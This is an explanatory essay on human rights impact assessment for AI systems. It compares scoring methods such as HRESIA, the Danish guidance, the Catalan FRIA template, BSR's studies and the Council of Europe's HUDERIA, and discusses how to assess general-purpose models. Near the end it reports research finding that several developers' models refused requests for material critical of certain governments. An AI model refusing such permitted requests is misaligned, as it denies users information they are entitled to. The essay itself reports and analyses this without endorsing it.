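Experts choose the ratings based on case law, the literature and the legal framework, and Mantelero says that they can estimate only a range of risk. He still held this view in October 2024, when he stressed the importance of expert-based assessment at a meeting on high-risk AI, according to the *FRA Expert Meeting on Assessing High-Risk AI* (2025).

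The numbers are therefore no more precise than the judgements behind them, and small disagreements can change them a lot. If an assessor thought leaked recordings of a child were seriously difficult to put right, the effort score would be 3 instead of 2, and the doll's severity score for privacy would rise from 5 to 8. The book promises "measurable and comparable evidence", but it also lets assessors adapt the likelihood table to the product, so scores from two teams are comparable only if both used the same table.

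The scores are more useful within a single assessment. The safeguards against hacking reduce the likelihood score from 2 to 1, a change that the word "low" doesn't show. Separate ratings also force people who disagree about a risk to say whether they disagree about its probability, reach or gravity, or about the chance of repairing the harm. A written explanation could do the same, but it is easier to leave vague.

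Averaging across rights is harder to defend. Mantelero warns that an average treats every right as equally important and calls the result somewhat imprecise. He prefers a radial graph with a separate axis for each right. Yet his summary of the doll case includes an average, which falls from medium/high to medium/low. Anyone who read only that line would not know that the level for safety had stayed the same.

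### The Catalan template and the 2026 note

Mantelero (2024) applies this work to the Article 27 duty in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*. He traces the FRIA back to HRIA and sets out the main elements of a template, which he thinks organisations can also use where Article 27 does not apply.

The Catalan Data Protection Authority presented a full version of the method to the Parliament of Catalonia on 28 January 2025. Mantelero led the working group, which tested it on four real cases, whereas the doll was hypothetical. His university, which is not an independent judge, said the cases showed how to streamline the procedure by avoiding long checklists. The guide, whose Croatian edition is called *Model FRIA* (Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025), was written by academics and people from a bank and a town council.

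On 7 October 2026 the Catalan authority released a free desktop program based on the template. According to *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026), users describe the system, select the affected rights, give each right four ratings and enter safeguards, and the program then recalculates the risk. The authority warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters. The program can apply the rules consistently, but it cannot detect whether a company has understated the risks of its own product.

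The undated *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines the same matrices as HRESIA with a data protection assessment. The part on fundamental rights takes up the last five of its 64 pages. This arrangement is awkward given Mantelero's May 2026 note for applicants to EU research programmes. According to Rijo (2026), *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, the note warns that assessing other rights through a data protection assessment largely obscures the reasoning about them.

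The note is advice, and Mantelero's text carries a notice that it is not official EU guidance. It may still have some force because, under its checklist, ethics reviewers should request an assessment if a proposal lacks one. Its legal research is older than its date suggests. Rijo points out that its web sources were last consulted between January and May 2024 and that it does not mention the Digital Omnibus.

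Rijo also reports that the note drops numeric scores and averages. Researchers instead rate each right separately as low, medium, high or very high. This removes the false precision of a 5 or a 12, but the rating still depends on HRESIA's four factors: probability, exposure, gravity and the effort of reversing the harm. Dropping the numbers does not by itself protect a small group from a low rating.

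## Assessing general-purpose AI, which has no single use

Scoping, the first step in both the Danish method and HRESIA, depends on knowing what a product is for and whom it may affect. Neither is fixed for a general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot. The same model can mark homework, summarise a medical record and draft a court filing, and its provider may not know which of these a customer plans to use it for.

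Neither method was written for general-purpose AI. Kernell and Veiberg's 2020 cases are products with fairly specific uses, and Mantelero designed HRESIA for individual products or projects. Some of their tools are still useful here, but other people have done most of the work of adapting them.

Assessors often cannot tell whether something an AI system produces is harmful without knowing what the system is used for. *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025), by BSR, a non-profit consultancy whose members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, gives the example of the sentence "I will kill you". A chatbot that teaches children should never produce it, but a program for writing fiction may need to.

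### A doll without a script

Mantelero says his ratings for Hello Barbie would change completely if AI generated the doll's speech, but he does not work out new ones. The right-hand column below, which re-rates freedom of thought using HRESIA's tables, is an illustration and not his assessment.

| | Scripted doll (Mantelero) | Doll with generated speech (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2 | 3 |
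| Exposure | 2 | 4 |
| Likelihood | 3, medium | 12, very high |
| Gravity | 1 | 3 |
| Effort | 1 | 2 |
| Severity | 1, low | 5, medium |
| Overall level | Medium | High |

Probability rises because nobody has read the doll's lines in advance, and a child can steer the conversation towards religion, divorce or war. Exposure is 4 because every child who plays with the doll hears generated speech. Gravity is 3 because a doll that answers any question could, over months, press one view on a child who sees it as a friend. Effort is only 2 because parents can still talk to the child, though they first have to find out what the doll said.

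The exposure rating of 4 is easy to dispute. Perhaps only some children would ever hear anything that bears on their beliefs, and an exposure of 2 would cut the likelihood score from 12 to 5. The 4 follows Mantelero's reasoning on privacy, where he counted every child whom the default settings put at risk. The gravity rating is just as debatable but affects the result less. Lowering it from 3 to 2 would give a severity of 3, which is still medium, and the overall level would stay high.

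Testers could estimate the probability by holding a few thousand conversations with the doll, talking as children of different ages do, and counting the replies that push a view. Their result would apply only to the version of the model they tested.

The safeguards would have to change too. Mantelero's safeguards of a diverse writing team and a visual map of the doll's content both depend on the doll having a script. Without one, the toy company would have to restrict topics, filter replies or let parents read transcripts. Letting parents read transcripts would again endanger a child who tells the doll about a violent parent.

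Even so, this case is easy because the product is still a doll, and the toy company knows its users are children and can carry out the whole assessment. The company that supplies the model cannot do the same for every product its customers build.

### A million people below the threshold

A large user base can also make a harm to many people look small in scope. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot has a billion users and a fault exposes the private conversations of 0.1% of them, or a million people. The lowest population threshold for scope in the Danish severity table is 5%, which here is 50 million users, so the harm is too small for even a C when measured against all users.

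As in the sentencing case, the rating changes if assessors measure the same people against a smaller group to which they all belong.

| Comparison | Size | Share affected | Scope rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users, as the total population | 1 billion | 0.1% | None |
| Users who speak one language | 40 million | 2.5% | C |
| Users from one religious minority | 4 million | 25% | B |
| Members of that minority who discussed their faith with the chatbot | 1.5 million | 67% | A |

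The third row adds numbers to Kernell and Veiberg's example of a religious minority. They prefer to use the group's percentage, which is sensible when the fault singles out the minority. But if the million victims have nothing in common, no such group exists and the harm stays at the bottom of the table. The table is also inconsistent there, because a C for an identifiable group has no lower limit. If assessors called "all users" a group, a harm to one person in a billion would get a C.

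HRESIA has a similar weakness, because a million people out of a billion would count as "very few" and get an exposure rating of 1.

The simplest fix is to record the absolute number of people affected beside the percentage and let either one raise the rating. This fits the UN Guiding Principles' definition of scope, but on a service this large almost every fault would then get an A. BSR likewise expects the scope of harm from generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other media) to be very large in almost every case. Assessors would therefore have to rank harms mainly by scale and remediability, which both depend on how the system is used.

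### Dividing the work between provider and deployer

The main adaptation is to split the assessment. BSR illustrates the supply chain with a fictional example in which an AI lab sells access to its model, a software company uses the model to build an app that turns video calls into meeting notes, and a pharmaceutical company buys the app for its staff. In the terms used here, the lab is a model provider, the software company is a system provider, and the pharmaceutical company is the deployer.

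Suppose the app often misreports what people with strong accents say, and managers at the pharmaceutical company consult the app's notes when they decide on promotions. The errors, otherwise only irritating, could then lead to discrimination at work. The lab can test how well its model handles accents, and the software company can test the app on recorded meetings, but only the pharmaceutical company knows how its managers use the notes, so none of the three could find this harm alone.

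Information therefore has to pass in both directions. BSR wants model providers to publish the model's purpose, how they trained and tested it, the risks they found and the safeguards they added. It also wants them to use their own human rights assessments to write guidance on building products with the model, which they could require by contract that developers follow. Deployers should regularly report problems to the company that built the system, which may need the model provider's help to fix them.

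In practice, this exchange often fails. BSR notes that a model provider has no commercial need to deal with its customers beyond the sale. If an app is sold through a reseller, the company that built it may have no contact with the organisations using it. Many deployers are also small and lack the money or skill to carry out an assessment. BSR recommends giving people who have been harmed a single point of contact to coordinate the remedy, so that the companies cannot keep sending them to one another.

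The Guiding Principles give providers a further reason to share what they know. In one of Kernell and Veiberg's examples, a developer sells a hiring algorithm without telling buyers about discrimination risks it knew of, and so contributes to the harm. In another, a developer sells off-the-shelf body-language recognition to a police force, and the force's use of it leads to more wrongful arrests of minorities, but the developer is only directly linked to that harm. Staying silent about a known risk can make a provider partly responsible for the remedy. A general warning that "outputs may be biased" should not be enough to avoid this, because a recruiter cannot learn from it which applicants the model treats unfairly.

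### Choosing the uses to assess

A model provider can study only some uses of its model. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025), a companion guide, allows an assessment to cover a model, a product, a single use, a market or even one sale, and advises that the narrower the subject, the more specific the findings should be. A provider could therefore list the likely uses and misuses of its model, rank them by how severe the harm could be, and carry out an ordinary HRIA on the top few. Fake nude images and advice to courts would rank above help with holiday planning, even if holiday planning were far more common.

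Such a list contains only what someone has thought of. For new products, Kernell and Veiberg's guidance includes a foresight exercise, contributed by Dunstan Allison-Hope of BSR. Participants choose a plausible future development and work out its immediate social, technological, economic, environmental and political effects. They then trace the second- and third-order effects, compare all the effects with a list of human rights, and think of ways to prevent the harm. In the guidance's example, driverless cars are everywhere, and one identifies its passenger as a wanted person and traps them inside while someone calls the police. The rights at stake include freedom of movement and freedom from arbitrary arrest.

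For talking toys, the exercise might begin by imagining a future in which most small children own one. Children would ask the toy some questions they would otherwise ask a parent. Toy companies would hold years of recordings of family life, and a parent in a custody dispute might ask a court for access to them. A list of rights drawn up for the toy alone could easily miss the right to family life. The exercise adds rights to the list but does not rank them, and the guidance does not present it as a substitute for an HRIA.

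### Harm that accumulates

Kernell and Veiberg also ask assessors to consider cumulative impacts, the combined effects of several products or activities on the same people. In their example, a biased algorithm refuses a person credit. The refusal lowers the person's score in connected systems, which makes insurance harder to get, and the lack of insurance counts against them when they apply for a good job. Each company made one small decision and may see no reason to feel responsible for the result.

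General-purpose models make this kind of harm more likely, because one flaw can appear in many products. Applicants who took time off to raise children can apply elsewhere if one employer's software undervalues them, but that may not help if most employers use software built on the same model. An HRIA of any single product would identify only a modest harm.

Harm can also accumulate through repetition within one product. BSR's companion guide notes that one sexist picture from an image generator does little damage, but millions of them may contribute to violence against women. It also describes a user who asks a chatbot for several harmless pieces of code, then uses another tool to assemble them into a malicious program. Testing either tool alone would probably not reveal the problem.

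Kernell and Veiberg recommend that companies share their findings, since responding to cumulative harm usually requires several companies to act. This is optimistic when the companies are competitors. A model provider is better placed to act because it supplies the model behind many of the products concerned.

### Published assessments

Companies have published little of this work. BSR's companion guide reported in February 2025 that BSR and others had carried out many standalone AI assessments for companies, but none had been published in full. BSR's main study says that "few" had been, and points to Microsoft's assessment of its enterprise cloud and AI. In *Making sure AI serves people and knowledge stays human*, the Wikimedia Foundation has since announced an HRIA of how AI and machine learning interact with its projects, but these are mainly reference works, not a general-purpose model.

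The main study is the fullest published example of a human rights assessment for generative AI, although it covers the whole industry rather than a particular product. It extends along the value chain from data suppliers to individual users but leaves out hardware and infrastructure. BSR drew on desk research, its own unpublished assessments of generative AI products, and interviews with researchers, civil society organisations and companies at every stage of the chain. It then examined six groups of rights: equality, access to information, privacy, economic and social rights, bodily integrity, and freedom of thought.

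One of BSR's central findings is that model providers may be unable to deal with all the risks themselves, and may be wrong to try. For example, a model that refuses all hateful language is useless to people who moderate or study hate speech. The organisations closest to a particular use can see its risks better, but often lack the resources to act. BSR also warns that a flaw in the training data is expensive to correct later, because the provider may have to retrain the model.

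The study does not rank harms by severity and likelihood in the usual way. BSR considers severity only at a high level, because how serious a harm is and how likely it is to be repaired depend on the context. It also finds a likelihood analysis less informative for such a broad subject. This approach is honest, but it defeats much of the purpose of an HRIA, because a company can learn from the study how harm arises but not which harm to address first.

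The UN human rights office has produced similarly broad guidance. Its B-Tech project, which applies the Guiding Principles to technology, published three papers on generative AI with BSR's help. They cover the Principles' value for this technology, company practices, and the rights at risk. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI*, the project's approach covers companies that supply AI knowledge and resources as well as those that develop or operate AI systems. The project also asks states for a mix of regulation, guidance, incentives and transparency requirements.

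*A UN Report on AI and human rights highlights dangers* (Lazzaro, 2024) describes the third paper, a taxonomy of ten rights that generative AI may harm. The rights include privacy, work, children's rights, and freedom from physical and psychological harm, with real examples for each. An assessor could use the taxonomy as a first checklist, but it has no separate heading for the right to a fair trial, the main right at stake in the Danish sentencing case. BSR warns in its companion guide that assessments based only on a ready-made taxonomy are more likely to miss harms, and recommends going through all internationally recognised rights.

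### The Council of Europe's method

HUDERIA is a voluntary method for assessing the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) combines the general procedure, which its Committee of Ministers approved in February 2025, with a set of practical questions approved a year later. The procedure's four elements are analysing the system's context, engaging with stakeholders, assessing the risks in detail and planning how to mitigate them. Users can leave out or reorder parts, and should review the results throughout the system's life.

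HUDERIA divides severity into the same three components as the Guiding Principles and treats probability separately. Its scope rating includes how long the effects last. The Council of Europe also gives examples of affected populations in absolute numbers, calling 10,000 job applicants moderate, 1.2 million insurance customers large and 50 million users of a digital identity system very large. The million chatbot users who fell below the Danish threshold would be close to the "large" example.

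HUDERIA has no fixed formula for combining the ratings, so two organisations could follow it faithfully and reach different results. It suggests, but does not require, that any formula take account of grave harms to a few people as well as mild harms to many. This could protect the small groups that HRESIA can underrate.

Unlike the UN Guiding Principles, HUDERIA has assessors weigh a system's benefits against its risks. They do this in an early step, where they also consider whether the use is incompatible with human rights, so a large benefit need not settle the matter. Still, a company keen to launch a product will find it easier to argue about benefits than about incompatibility.

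HUDERIA assesses AI systems starting from their purpose, and has no separate procedure for general-purpose models. Some of its questions concern the model inside a system, such as whether its design could introduce bias, whether anyone has tested it properly, and whether its outputs are hard to predict or explain (large language models are given as an example). The 2026 edition appeared before the planned guidance on who should do what, so it leaves open how the provider and deployer should divide the work.

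The Council of Europe's guidance is more helpful on reassessment. It recommends updating or repeating the assessment when a system is given a new purpose. Its example is face recognition that people use to log in, which is later used to spot petty criminals at a concert. A general-purpose model can also change while its use stays the same. The provider may update it overnight, leaving the deployer with an assessment of the old version. Deployers therefore need notice of updates, and ideally access to the old version until they have tested the new one.

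### What EU law asks of model providers

The EU AI Act does not require the provider of a general-purpose model to carry out a FRIA. Article 53 of the 2024 text requires the provider to keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of many open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, although they have the least control over what others do with their models.

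The EU AI Act addresses general-purpose models' risks to fundamental rights mainly through Article 55, which covers only models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Their providers must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes significant negative effects on fundamental rights that can spread widely through the products built on a model.

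A deployer's FRIA under Article 27 is much more specific, covering one high-risk use and the groups of people it may affect. The model provider considers harm across the whole EU, so a grave injustice to 200 benefit claimants in one town would probably never appear in its assessment. The town council ought to identify it in its FRIA, but may know very little about the model. In similar cases, deployers may rely on a provider's existing assessment, which saves work but is risky if the provider had a different population in mind.

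### The model or its uses?

The best argument for assessing the model itself is that some harms come from the model and recur wherever people use it. Research by Meta's Oversight Board, reported by CounterVortex, found that models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, were far less likely to criticise repressive governments. They most often refused requests for critical material about China, Thailand, Cambodia and Saudi Arabia. The cause is unclear. A newspaper or school that builds an app on one of these models could pass the restriction on without noticing, and an assessment of the app might well not test for it.

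Other harms occur before anyone uses the model. The training data may contain people's private information, and the workers who label it may have to look at disturbing material for low pay. A provider also needs to assess an open release in advance, because it cannot recall the copies. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) supports using human rights as a basis for evaluating models, because human rights provide clear and internationally recognised standards.

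One argument for assessing only the uses of a model is that the model on its own has no identifiable rights-holders to consult and no setting in which to judge severity. Existing tests do not solve this problem. BSR points out that many of them measure a model's capabilities rather than its effects on people, and that good results can give companies a false sense of security.

This is a strong objection to giving a model a single human rights rating, but the provider can still assess the training data, the working conditions, the release decision and any behaviour that recurs across uses, and leave the final severity ratings to those who know the use. The largest providers also know some of the uses themselves. OpenAI, as BSR notes, develops its models, builds ChatGPT on them and offers it directly to the public, so it is both provider and deployer of that product. It knows what the product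 is, has direct contact with the users and could carry out a full HRIA of it.
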